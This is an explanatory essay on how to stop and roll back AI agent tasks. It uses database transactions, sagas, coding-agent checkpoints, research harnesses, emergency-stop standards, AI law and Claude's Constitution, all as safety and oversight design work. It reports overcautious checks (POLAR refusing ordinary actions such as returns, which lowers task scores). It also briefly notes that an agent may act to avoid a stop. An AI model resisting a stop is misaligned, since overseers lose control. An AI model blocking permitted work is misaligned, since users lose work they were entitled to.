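An administrator can choose how abruptly to stop PostgreSQL because it can always recover from its log. PostgreSQL's *Shutting Down the Server* describes three modes, each triggered by a different signal to the supervisor, the process that manages all the others.

| Mode | Signal | Open sessions | Next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | SIGTERM | Finish normally; no new connections | Normal |
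| Fast | SIGINT | Abort their current transactions and exit | Normal |
| Immediate | SIGQUIT | End at once, with SIGKILL after 5 seconds for any that remain | Replays the log |

A smart shutdown can last indefinitely, because one user can hold it up by leaving a session open. In a fast shutdown, the supervisor sends SIGTERM to each session's process, which then aborts its transaction. When the supervisor itself receives SIGTERM, it instead waits for work to finish.

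In all three modes, no half-finished transfer survives. An immediate shutdown leaves unfinished changes on the disk, but they have no commit record, so PostgreSQL ignores them after the restart. The main drawback is a slower start. Advocates of crash-only software wanted every program to work this way.

Although the log protects the data, PostgreSQL recommends the immediate mode only for emergencies. It also advises against sending SIGKILL directly to the supervisor, because this leaves shared memory unreleased and can leave orphaned session processes that an administrator must kill by hand.

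### What an agent would need

To abort an agent's task the way a database aborts a transaction, the harness would need a defined beginning and end for the task, a record of every change, a way to reverse each change, and isolation between the task and everyone else's work.

An agent's task usually starts with a user's message, but its end is harder to identify because the agent's loop can stop with the job half done. Somebody therefore has to define what counts as a commit. For a batch of 100 billing accounts being moved to a new system, the commit could be the moment when all 100 are in the new system, match the originals, and are gone from the old one.

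The harness would have to record each change, including the old data, before the tool makes it. A record that the agent deleted 100 accounts doesn't contain the data needed to restore them. Recording the agent's commands isn't enough either, because a short command can run a script that alters hundreds of files not named in the command.

Some changes cannot be undone, and a harness could check for this before it acts. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), people sorted each tool's actions into five tiers, from those with an exact inverse, through those that somebody can offset at a cost such as a cancellation fee, to those with no remedy. Before each action that changes something, the software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is too low.

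This cautious check improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of simulated customer service. The strongest model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Kang and colleagues stress that task scores do not measure harm prevented, but the result suggests that an agent limited to reversible actions would often fail to do its job.

Isolation is simple for files, because the agent can work on a copy. For the billing migration, the company could have the agent copy accounts into a holding area of the new system, which the invoicing program would ignore until each batch commits. If the agent were stopped partway through batch 7, the old system would still invoice those accounts, and the stop would do no harm. This requires somebody to design the new system with an abort in mind.

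### File checkpoints in coding agents

Coding agents already offer a limited form of rollback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains that the software backs up a file before the agent's editing tools modify it. If the user later rewinds to a checkpoint, Claude Code deletes files the agent created after that point and restores the old contents of files the agent modified. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days.

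This works like a log with old values, but it covers only part of what the agent can do:

- Changes made by shell commands are generally missing, so a rewind may not bring back a file that the agent deleted with a command. Anthropic notes an exception for files that the agent had already changed with its editing tools.
- Edits by most subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, are missing too.
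- The software normally doesn't record changes that the user or another session makes, unless they affect the same files.
- A rewind skips files that the project reaches through certain kinds of link.

Anthropic tells users to keep relying on version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's agent for the command line, has other gaps. According to GitHub, it doesn't capture individual files over 10 MB, and it captures no changes at all if the agent changes more than 500 files in response to one prompt, so the largest jobs get the least protection. If the billing company stored each account as a file, the migration would create 100 files and delete 100 in every batch, passing the 500-file limit during the third of its 12 batches.

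GitHub also gives conflicting descriptions of what a rewind changes. Its main explanation is that a rewind restores only files that Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. But GitHub also warns that a rewind reverts the entire workspace, including the user's own edits, and deletes new files. It is therefore safer for users to save any work of their own outside the folder first.

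Tabnine uses a more thorough method for its coding agent. Before a tool call runs, it saves the call and a snapshot of all the project's files in a hidden Git repository, so that the agent can propose the call again after a restore. Restoring the snapshot can undo changes made by any tool, but only to the project's files.

Replit runs a service on which an agent builds and hosts apps, and its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that each checkpoint includes the contents of the app's database. A rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and even then it restores only the development database. Restoring the production database, which real customers use, needs a separate procedure. Leaving the data unchanged by default is sensible, because customers may have placed orders since the checkpoint and restoring the old data would erase them, but it can also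 leave old code running against new data.

### Rolling back an agent's failed attempts

Researchers have built more complete systems, mostly to help agents recover from their own mistakes. None of the three below was tested with a stop request, but each shows how well some part of an abort works for agents.

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, is the closest to a database. Each repair attempt can run at most 20 commands, and only one agent at a time can change anything. The software records the starting state and, after the attempt, scores the service's health by counting alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo program reverses the recorded actions, starting with the most recent. The software refuses any action it can't reverse or replaces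 it with one it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison between versions is still useful. The full system solved nine of 13 repair problems. A version that made only one attempt solved two, and one that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved three. Retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from a clean state. The undo program needed no judgement from a language model, which supports leaving undoing to ordinary code.

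The isolation in STRATUS is weaker than a database's. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the software undoes it. Other agents see only the score of 15 before and after, but customers using the service in the meantime would be affected by the more severe fault. The undo program can restore the service's settings, but it can't recover orders that customers failed to place.

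*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea to data analysis by dividing an agent's work into cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check fails, the software discards that cycle's files, keeps the failed attempt out of the agent's memory and tries again up to twice. On a benchmark of 104 data-science tasks, the system scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0% when both used the same Qwen model. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, the lead shrank to about three points.

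Part of that lead probably comes from extra exploring and checking, since the system ran more than twice as many code steps. In a narrower test that better isolates the effect of rollback, leaving failed attempts in the files and memory reduced the score on one group of tasks from 90.0% to 78.3%. An agent's conversation can therefore need undoing as much as its files. Claude Code lets users restore either one separately, but restoring only the files leaves the agent with a record of work that no longer exists.

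In Sun and colleagues' definition of a transaction, the software rolls back the effects of a failure or compensates for them, but their tests involve files in the agent's own workspace, where discarding work is easy. DART deals with the harder case, in which later work has already used the result to be undone.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds a meeting time and then sends invitations. If the assistant later discovers that it used an outdated calendar, its harness can easily restore the first step and run it again. But the invitations have already gone out, and the new search may produce a different time. A database has the same kind of problem when a cascading abort reaches a dependent transaction that has already committed.

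DART divides a task into subtasks and saves checkpoints for each. Before restoring a checkpoint, it checks whether any completed later subtask has used output that the restore would undo, and whether the restore would cross an effect that people have marked as irreversible. If either is true, DART blocks the restore and reruns the whole task. In an audit of 47 recoveries, Yang and colleagues found no unsafe restore among the 35 that DART allowed and no needless block among the other 12.

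In a scheduling test where later work depended on the failed step, a restore built on LangGraph's checkpoints failed every time. DART succeeded and repeated one action, while a full rerun repeated about 25. These results depend on people describing each subtask's inputs, outputs and effects in advance, and on failures that the software can detect. A stop request meets at least the second condition, because nobody has to detect it.

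DART's fallback, a full rerun, would be wrong after a stop. Yang and colleagues treat a full rerun as safe but wasteful, and in their tests it always succeeded. In the billing migration, though, it would email 600 customers a second time and continue a job that somebody had just ended. If a harness can't safely undo a step after a stop, it should leave the step as it is and report it.

Little of this has been tested with real customers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that evidence for reliability practices in agents, including rollback, comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

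### Aborting the billing migration

Suppose the harness had logged every change in the billing migration, and the company treated the whole job as one transaction. An abort would restore the 600 originals the agent deleted in batches 1 to 6 and remove the 700 copies it made in batches 1 to 7, leaving all 1,200 accounts in the old system.

The harness would undo the agent's steps in reverse, which here gives the right order without anyone having to plan it. For each finished batch, the agent copied the accounts and then deleted the originals, so the harness would restore the originals before removing the copies. If it removed the copies first and then crashed, the only remaining record of those customers would be in its log. If the agent had switched on maintenance mode at the start, the harness would switch it off last, once all the accounts were in order.

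But the 600 emails would now be false, and the outcome of the refund would still be unknown. As with batch 7, the harness would also have to check the copies for new payments before removing them.

The company could avoid most of this by treating each batch as its own transaction, which commits when the batch is complete.

| After the abort | Whole job as one transaction | Each batch as a transaction |
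|---|---|---|
| Originals restored | 600 | 0 |
| Copies removed | 700 | 100 |
| Emails made false | 600 | 0 |
| Accounts in the old system | 1,200 | 600 |
| Accounts in the new system | 0 | 600 |

With separate batches, the harness has far less to undo and every customer is in exactly one system, but both systems have to stay in service until somebody decides whether to continue. If the new system is calculating bills wrongly, moving the 600 customers back will take a second, larger operation. A savepoint after each batch would let the harness undo batch 7 alone, but the six earlier batches would remain provisional, and the company would have to keep them hidden from its invoicing program for the whole migration.

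### Whether "stop" means "undo"

Makers of coding agents mostly treat stopping and undoing as separate requests. In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the agent and "keeps the work done so far", according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Undoing that work takes another command. In Copilot CLI, cancelling lets a file write in progress finish and abandons the remaining changes, and users can rewind only once the agent is idle. These designs show what the product teams chose, but how often people rewind after a stop would be better evidence of what users want.

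The separation makes sense because a user who stops an agent and keeps its work can usually still undo it a minute later. If stopping the agent automatically undoes three hours of good work, the user may have to pay for it again and may lose the evidence of what went wrong. Keeping the work is a worse default when it will soon be too late to undo it, for example because invoices will go out in ten minutes.

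A mistaken undo would do less harm if users could reverse it. Replit lets users roll forward again after a rollback, as long as they haven't made new changes. A database can't restore the work of an aborted transaction, so a program has to run the transaction again from the beginning.

Undoing work also takes many further actions. In the billing migration, a full abort would delete 700 records and recreate 600 after somebody had told the agent to stop. Someone watching the new system would see the agent delete hundreds of customers just after receiving a stop request. Its first undo command would count as disobedience in the shutdown tests described earlier.

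Nobody objects when a database does this, because whoever starts a transaction accepts that stopping it means undoing it. The database also reverses the changes without involving the program that requested them. It only restores recorded values, which requires no new decisions. An agent that is told only to "stop" and then works out its own way to reverse the migration is choosing new actions after somebody has withdrawn its permission to act.

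An undo is therefore easiest to justify when the company agrees to it before the task begins and the harness carries it out from a log. For the migration, the company could agree that a stop undoes the open batch and keeps the finished ones. If somebody then wanted to reverse the finished batches too, the harness could report that this would mean restoring 600 originals, removing 600 copies and making 600 emails false, and wait for a separate instruction.

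## Effects that cannot be rolled back

A harness with a good enough log can restore 600 deleted customer records, but it can't unsend 600 emails. Database researchers have two main responses to this limit. The system can delay an action until nobody is likely to want it undone, or it can follow the action with another that makes up for it.

### Three kinds of action

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts a program's actions by whether they must be undone, and can be, when a transaction aborts. An *unprotected* action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. The system can reverse a *protected* action, such as changing a database record, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Nobody can undo a *real* action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, once it has happened. Gray compares a log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which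 let him retrace his steps but could not revive the Minotaur he had killed.

The steps of the billing migration fall into all three classes.

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running the backup job | Unprotected | The company can discard half a backup and start again |
| Copying and deleting records | Protected | The harness can reverse both if it saved the old data first |
| Switching on maintenance mode | Protected | The harness can switch it off, though customers don't get the lost hours back |
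| Emailing customers | Real | Nobody can make a customer unread an email |
| Requesting the refund | Real | The billing company can't take the money back by itself |

An action's class depends partly on timing. Deleting a record becomes a real action, one that cannot be undone, if nobody has a copy. Sending an email becomes a real action only when the message leaves the company's own queue.

Gray's rule is to delay real actions, which cannot be undone, until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records them in a log. If the transaction aborts, the system never carries them out. If the computer crashes while carrying them out, the system starts again from the beginning of the log and uses each action's sequence number to discard duplicates.

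The rule works badly when a task involves other organisations. Suppose a travel agent reserves a flight, a car and a hotel room for a customer who thinks of the trip as a single purchase. The airline considers its reservation complete, and the agent can't abort it alone. If the customer calls off the trip, the agent has to run a *compensating transaction*, such as cancelling the reservation. Accountants have long corrected wrong entries in a similar way, by adding a new entry instead of erasing the old one.

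### Sagas

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned this idea into the *saga*, a general method for long tasks. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) describes a saga as a set of smaller transactions that can commit before the whole saga does. If the saga later aborts, compensating transactions cancel the effects of those already committed.

A saga has steps T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub>, each with a compensation, C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub>. The method promises one of two sequences:

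- if the saga finishes: T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>
- if it stops after step j: T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>, …, C<sub>1</sub>

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) starts the compensations at C<sub>j−1</sub> instead, because in its case step j failed and left nothing to compensate. If a stop request arrives while step j is running, the software must first find out whether that step took effect.

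One example is a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If somebody stops the task after the train booking, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. The traveller is left with no bookings but may owe cancellation fees.

A compensation therefore achieves less than a rollback. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, point out that a rollback leaves no evidence of either the action or its reversal. If a bank compensates for a transfer by sending the money back without charging a fee, both payments still appear on the statement.

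A saga also lacks isolation. Each step is visible to others as soon as it commits, so they may act on it before the compensation runs. A compensation should therefore reverse only the saga's own change. Suppose a saga adds $200 to Ben's balance of $300, and Ben then spends $50, leaving $450. Restoring the old balance of $300 would wipe out the record of Ben's spending. Subtracting $200 leaves the correct balance, $250. Gray recommends recording such differences where possible, because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order.

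Instead of going back, a system can use *forward recovery*, which corrects the problem and carries on. In a saga, this means retrying the failed step and running the rest. Forward recovery makes sense if a computer crashes at step 11 of 12, but after a stop request the harness would first need the requester's agreement.

Sometimes no good option is left. Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop whose customer cancels an order after the parcel has been sent. If it is too late to cancel the shipment, the shop can only send an apology that explains the situation.

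### When a compensation fails

A hotel's website may be down when the software tries to cancel a room. *Saga Pattern*, a guide from Temporal, whose software runs long business processes, recommends retrying a compensation, such as this cancellation, until it succeeds. If it fails permanently, the software should log the failure, continue with the other compensations and alert a person. Gray had a similar last resort in 1981, which was to send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

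When one compensation fails, the software should skip any others that depend on it. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, cancelling an order before it ships means unpacking the books and then adding them back to the stock count. If the unpacking fails, the second step would add books to the count while they are still sealed in a parcel.

Temporal also runs compensations when somebody cancels a task, so its advice applies to stop requests. The compensations have to run in a part of the program that the cancellation can't interrupt, because cancelling the task would otherwise cancel the clean-up too. Temporal advises against an overall time limit because it could also interrupt the clean-up.

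Open-ended clean-up conflicts with a strict limit on an agent's actions after a stop. It is reasonable for ordinary code that cancels three known bookings, since the hotel's website might be down for an hour, but much riskier for a model that chooses its own actions. Even for ordinary code, somebody needs a way to halt compensations that are wrong, such as refunds to the wrong customers. A second stop request could do this and leave a list of the compensations that have not run.

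### Why some participants can't stop alone

An action may also be in flight when the stop arrives, so that nobody yet knows whether it needs a compensation. Databases that share a transaction limit this uncertainty with a procedure called *two-phase commit*. Suppose Ana's bank and Ben's bank have to record the same $200 transfer, and a coordinator manages it:

1. The coordinator asks both banks whether they are ready to commit.
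2. Each bank saves enough information to either complete the transfer or undo it, then votes yes. A bank that can't do this votes no.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells them. If either votes no, both abort.

Gray compares this to a wedding. Either partner can back out until they say "I do", after which they wait for the minister to pronounce them married. Likewise, Ana's bank can abort by itself before it votes, but not after it votes yes, because the coordinator may already have told Ben's bank to commit. If Ana's bank receives a stop request while waiting for the coordinator's decision, it can't safely obey until it learns that decision.

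If the coordinator crashes at that moment, Ana's bank may have to wait with her money locked. Chang and Geng give this risk of blocking as one reason for choosing sagas. But the coordinator's log either contains the decision or shows that there was none, so both banks will eventually act on the same answer.

The unanswered refund request in the billing migration involves no coordinator or vote. The request may have been lost on the way, the payment company's system may have failed before acting on it, or the company may have made the refund and its reply was lost. The harness receives no reply in any of these cases, so the missing reply doesn't show which one occurred.

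### Resolving the unanswered refund

An *idempotency key* is a unique reference that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. Many services also let the caller check what happened to an earlier request with a status query.

| What the harness does | If the refund went through | If the request got lost |
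|---|---|---|
| Sends it again without a key | The customer gets a second refund | The customer gets the refund, after the stop |
| Sends it again with the same key | The payment company returns the first result | The customer gets the refund, after the stop |
| Sends a status query | The payment company confirms the refund | The payment company finds no record |

Engineers usually recommend idempotency keys so that programs can retry a request without repeating its effect. After a stop request, though, retrying may carry out a refund that the company no longer wants. Checking the refund's status first is better because it changes nothing.

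The payment company may answer "no record" while the original request is still waiting in a queue, and the request may then arrive a minute later. The harness could check again after the longest plausible delay. If the company allows it, the harness could also cancel the key so that the company rejects a late request.

Even the status query is an action taken after the stop. Ordinary code can send it, as long as the harness saved the key before requesting the refund and still has a password for reading the payment company's records. If the company revoked every password at once, a person would have to log in and check.

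The same uncertainty affects when to register a compensation. Colombo and Pace report that most designs register it after a step has finished. Temporal recommends registering it before the step starts, because a program may charge a card and then fail before it can report success. A compensation registered this early may run even though the charge never happened, in which case it should do nothing.

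### Atomix and the held-back email

Two systems from 2026 apply Gray's rule about real actions to agents. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that specifies how Atomix should treat the tool's effects. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds back the email and gives the agent a substitute reply that the message is queued.

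When every tool call in the group has returned, Atomix *seals* the transaction so that nothing more can join it. It then waits until no earlier work on the same reservations can still arrive, for example from another agent that is changing the dates. After that, it commits the transaction and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

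Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the transaction had already aborted. Causes of the aborts included a failed tool, a timeout and a veto just before the commit.

| Method | Wrongly sent emails (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

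Every method sent all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out, so Atomix did not avoid sending wrong emails by blocking everything. Two other methods that hold back effects also sent no wrong emails, but they required programmers to write more code for each tool. None of the tests used a stop request from a person, although for the email a stop would be another reason to abort.

Atomix looks less distinctive as a way to recover from faults. In simulated shop support tasks where 30% of tool calls hit an injected fault, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, but restoring a checkpoint and running again finished 16, effectively a tie. Six other methods each finished at most two.

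The last row of the table shows how much depends on the people who write the adapters. Atomix also can't hold back an action that doesn't pass through an adapter, or release several real actions at exactly the same moment. If the mail system failed after sending 40 of a batch's 100 emails, the other 60 customers would not have the news. Atomix would retry and then record which emails had gone out, leaving the rest to a person.

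### Cordon and the check on the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent changes files in a shadow copy that nobody else uses. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an *effect outbox*, with a record of the earlier results each one is based on. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes and outgoing actions together, then releases or discards them all.

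Checking the whole task can catch problems that checking each step separately would miss. For example, an agent investigating a fault might read a log containing a password, summarise the log and draft a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the password.

The test set had 45 tasks with hidden risks of this sort. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, noticed it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. The tasks were built around five kinds of risk that Cordon's design addresses, so the perfect score is stronger evidence of how Cordon handles those risks than of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

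Discarding the shadow copy took about 4 milliseconds. The agent could then resume correctly in all 15 trials, compared with 12 of 15 for the best method based on the version-control tool Git. These results make Cordon a promising way to stop an agent that works mostly on files. A stop before the commit leaves the real files unchanged and the messages unsent.

A stop during the release is harder to handle. If Cordon crashes after sending a message but before recording the outcome, it resends the message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records the available information for an audit or a compensating action. A harness could apply the same rule to the refund.

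### Planning the way back in advance

SagaLLM allows some actions to take effect before the whole task is finished, so it prepares actions to compensate for them before the task starts. When a traveller approves an itinerary, for example, the software pairs every booking with a cancellation. It stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and the links between bookings outside the model's conversation. If the flight falls through, the software can find the hotel and train bookings that depended on it, even if the model no longer keeps track of them.

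The evaluation of SagaLLM supports its record-keeping better than its compensations. Chang and Geng ran it in March 2025 on planning puzzles, using models that are now old. In one puzzle, a family has to cook a Thanksgiving dinner by 6 p.m. after a relative's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30, although its instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM has separate agents check plans against the stored rules, and Chang and Geng report that it followed the rules more consistently. The puzzle doesn't test whether compensations work in practice, such as whether a real hotel will accept a cancellation.

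POLAR goes further and blocks an action unless it can find a good enough sequence of steps to reverse it. Kang and colleagues caution that this sequence is a hypothesis, because POLAR never runs it to check.

They also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method. With one small model, this version raised the average score on airline tasks from 0.35 to 0.44, and POLAR raised it to 0.46. On shop tasks, both methods lowered the same model's score from 0.21 to 0.11. POLAR most often blocked returns of delivered goods, an ordinary customer request.

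It is unclear how much the search for an inverse contributed to the airline result. In a separate run, a version of POLAR that refused nearly every change improved the score by 0.087, while the full version improved it by 0.080. Refusing more actions may have helped as much as knowing how to reverse them. The planned sequence could still help a person who is about to stop an agent, since it lists the steps needed to reverse the work so far.

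### What holding back costs

The obvious drawback is delay. On the risky test set, tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds with Cordon when the policy was to approve every flagged action, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. When the policy was to reject them, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because risky tasks ended early. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon did not noticeably change how often the agent succeeded.

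In the billing migration, the length of the delay depends on when the company considers the work committed. If the harness held all emails until the twelfth batch was complete, none would have been sent by the time of a stop during batch 7, and the company could still move everyone back without having misinformed anyone. But customers in the first batch might notice that their accounts had changed hours before they were told why. If the harness released emails after each batch, customers would hear sooner, but 600 emails would already have been sent by the time of the stop and could not be recalled.

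The harness must also treat a stop as an abort. If the product reports interrupted and finished turns the same way, stopping the agent would cause an outbox that relies on that status to send the emails.

Other tasks can't continue without a real response. An agent that asks a supplier for a price needs the price, and a substitute reply saying that the question is in a queue doesn't help. Atomix makes reservations immediately partly so that the agent gets the companies' real confirmations. A harness can hold back fewer actions when an agent has to deal more with other people. When a task needs the response to a real action, the harness has to let that action through and rely on compensation if somebody stops the task later.

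A substitute reply can also mislead. If the agent tells a customer "I have emailed your confirmation" while the email is still in the outbox, and someone then stops the task, the customer will wait for an email that never arrives.

### Who writes the compensations

Kang and colleagues say SagaLLM's recovery relies on logic that a language model generates. This is risky if people stop the agent because the model has misunderstood the task, since the same misunderstanding can make the compensation fail. Suppose the agent has confused the old billing system with the new one. To compensate for copying a batch, it might try to delete the copies from the new system but delete the originals from the old one instead.

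Writing compensations before the task starts is safer than writing them after the stop, because a person or a second program can review them and try them on test data. People can also write them once for each tool, as they do for Atomix. People make mistakes too, as the test with the wrongly classified email showed, but their mistakes don't depend on whatever confused the agent.

Gray also suggested that each completed step return the name and details of its own compensating transaction, which the system would keep in a log that users could read. The payment company's refund tool, for example, could return a reference number along with the command that cancels the refund and the deadline for using it. The harness could then run that command without calling the model.

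Some compensations should wait for a person's approval even when they are correct. The natural compensation for 600 emails announcing a migration is 600 more saying it is off, and nobody can unsend those either. If the stop was a false alarm and the migration resumed, each customer would need a third email.

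## Deciding in advance which stop applies

Whoever stops the billing migration may have only seconds, too little time to work out whether to undo batch 7, whether the refund went through, or whether to trust the agent with a few more actions. Machine designers avoid this problem by deciding what each stop control does before the machine first runs.

### How designers choose a stop category

Designers choose a machine's stops as part of a *risk assessment*, which the international standard ISO 12100 sets out. They define what the machine is for, who will use it and how people might misuse it. They then list the hazards, including those that arise while the machine is stopping, and estimate each risk from how severe an injury could be and how likely it is. If a risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the assessment, because the change may add a new hazard. For example, a stronger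 brake on a saw might shake the workpiece loose.

According to Schneider Electric, a machine's risk assessment and functions determine which of the three stop categories it must have, so one machine can have several. Suppose a heavy saw blade coasts for 30 seconds without power but stops in three if the motor brakes it. Category 1 is the better emergency stop, because someone whose sleeve has caught in the blade can't wait 30 seconds. A light conveyor belt that friction stops in a fifth of a second gains almost nothing from braking, and Category 0 suits it better because fewer parts can fail.

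ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows category 0 or 1 but never category 2, which relies on the controls to keep a powered machine still. In an emergency, the controls themselves may have failed, and a rescuer may have to reach into the machine. A category 1 stop also relies on the controls, but only while the machine slows down.

As Perez notes, ISO 13850 also requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions, but the stop doesn't have to cut power to everything. If a magnet is holding a steel part, cutting its power would release the part, so designers leave the magnet on. Similarly, an agent's emergency stop should cut off its tools but leave logging on.

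The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the stop must also trigger or allow certain protective movements, such as rollers moving apart to free a trapped hand. A machine may therefore have to move after somebody presses the emergency button, but its designer chooses that movement in advance.

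Under the regulation, an emergency stop is a backup for other protections, not a substitute for them. By the same reasoning, a company that gives an agent access to every customer record should not rely on a stop button to make that access safe.

### Two stops on one escalator

The gentle stop on Washington's escalators stopped the steps within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), according to a 1989 newspaper report that Perez cites. From a typical speed of half a metre per second, an escalator slowing evenly over that distance takes about six seconds to stop. That is comfortable for a rider holding the handrail, but it would drag someone with trapped clothing another 1.5 metres.

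The red button always triggers an abrupt stop, so a rider who presses it doesn't have to choose between kinds of stop. An agent product could likewise have separate controls for "stop now" and "wrap up", so that a frightened user wouldn't have to explain which they wanted.

People also have to know about the button and be willing to press it. In February 2026 a man got stuck at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

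Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Makers of agent products face a similar choice. Putting the stop control deep in a menu would prevent accidental stops but delay necessary ones.

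### What the law requires of AI systems

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to let a human overseer halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not the billing migration. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

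Parts of the Act resemble the procedure for machines. According to Perez, the provider must assess before sale which oversight measures the system needs, and must describe them in the instructions for use. A company using the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think that following those instructions could still create a risk. But the Act doesn't define the safe state, or specify which actions a system may take to reach one or how long it may take. A provider could therefore claim that its agent complies whether it freezes at once or tidies up for ten minutes first.

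Perez compares stopping an AI agent with stopping an escalator, a chemical plant and a train to explain why the agent's stop is harder to regulate. Anyone can stop an escalator, but stopping a chemical plant takes trained operators. Halting a train affects the trains behind it, so a passenger's alarm has to reach the driver, and controllers have to manage the rest of the line. Stopping an AI agent can involve all these difficulties at once. Control is also divided among several companies, and the agent may act to avoid the stop.

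Perez lists six places where somebody could stop an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A stop at any one of them is incomplete. In the billing migration, for example, the model's provider could stop generating replies but could not cancel the refund.

Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and corporate policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those apply to a running AI system: the EU AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam. The Korean law allows the head of a central government agency to demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The Vietnamese law requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. None of the 40 specifies what a safe halt involves or the order of its steps. A Chinese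 measure comes closest to specifying what to preserve, by requiring providers to keep the relevant records when they stop a service because of a major security threat.

Workplace law in the United States is more specific and provides for a wind-down. When a court halts an operation because of imminent danger, it can order people to leave, but it must let those needed for a "safe and orderly" shutdown stay to carry it out.

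Perez recommends that, before putting an agent to work, the companies behind it agree on a plan for interrupting it. For some actions, such as transferring money, the law could also require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, so that an authorised person has time to intervene. These proposals would leave an agent with less to clean up, but they don't cover what the agent may do after a stop.

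### Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules for their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says that if Anthropic asks Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. Its reasons are that doing nothing, which it calls the "null action", is rarely harmful, and that being able to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. More generally, Claude should not use illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage to prevent someone with the appropriate authority from stopping it.

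Askell and colleagues also compare Claude to a surgeon who has doubts about an operation and should decline it rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise raise its concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

A half-finished batch does the same harm whoever stops it, so the surgeon passage fits awkwardly with the claim that doing nothing is rarely harmful, even though the passage is not about stop requests from other people. The two can be reconciled if somebody repairs the damage soon after the stop, but neither passage covers whether Claude may help with the repair. If Claude deleted the copies of batch 7 after a stop request, it would not have stopped, though it would not be lying or sabotaging anything.

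The constitution's advice on unverified messages leaves a similar gap. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of unverified requests to relax its caution than of unverified requests to increase it. A forged stop request looks like the second kind, but stopping in the middle of batch 7 might not be the cautious choice. Askell and colleagues expect to publish more detailed guidance for agents later.

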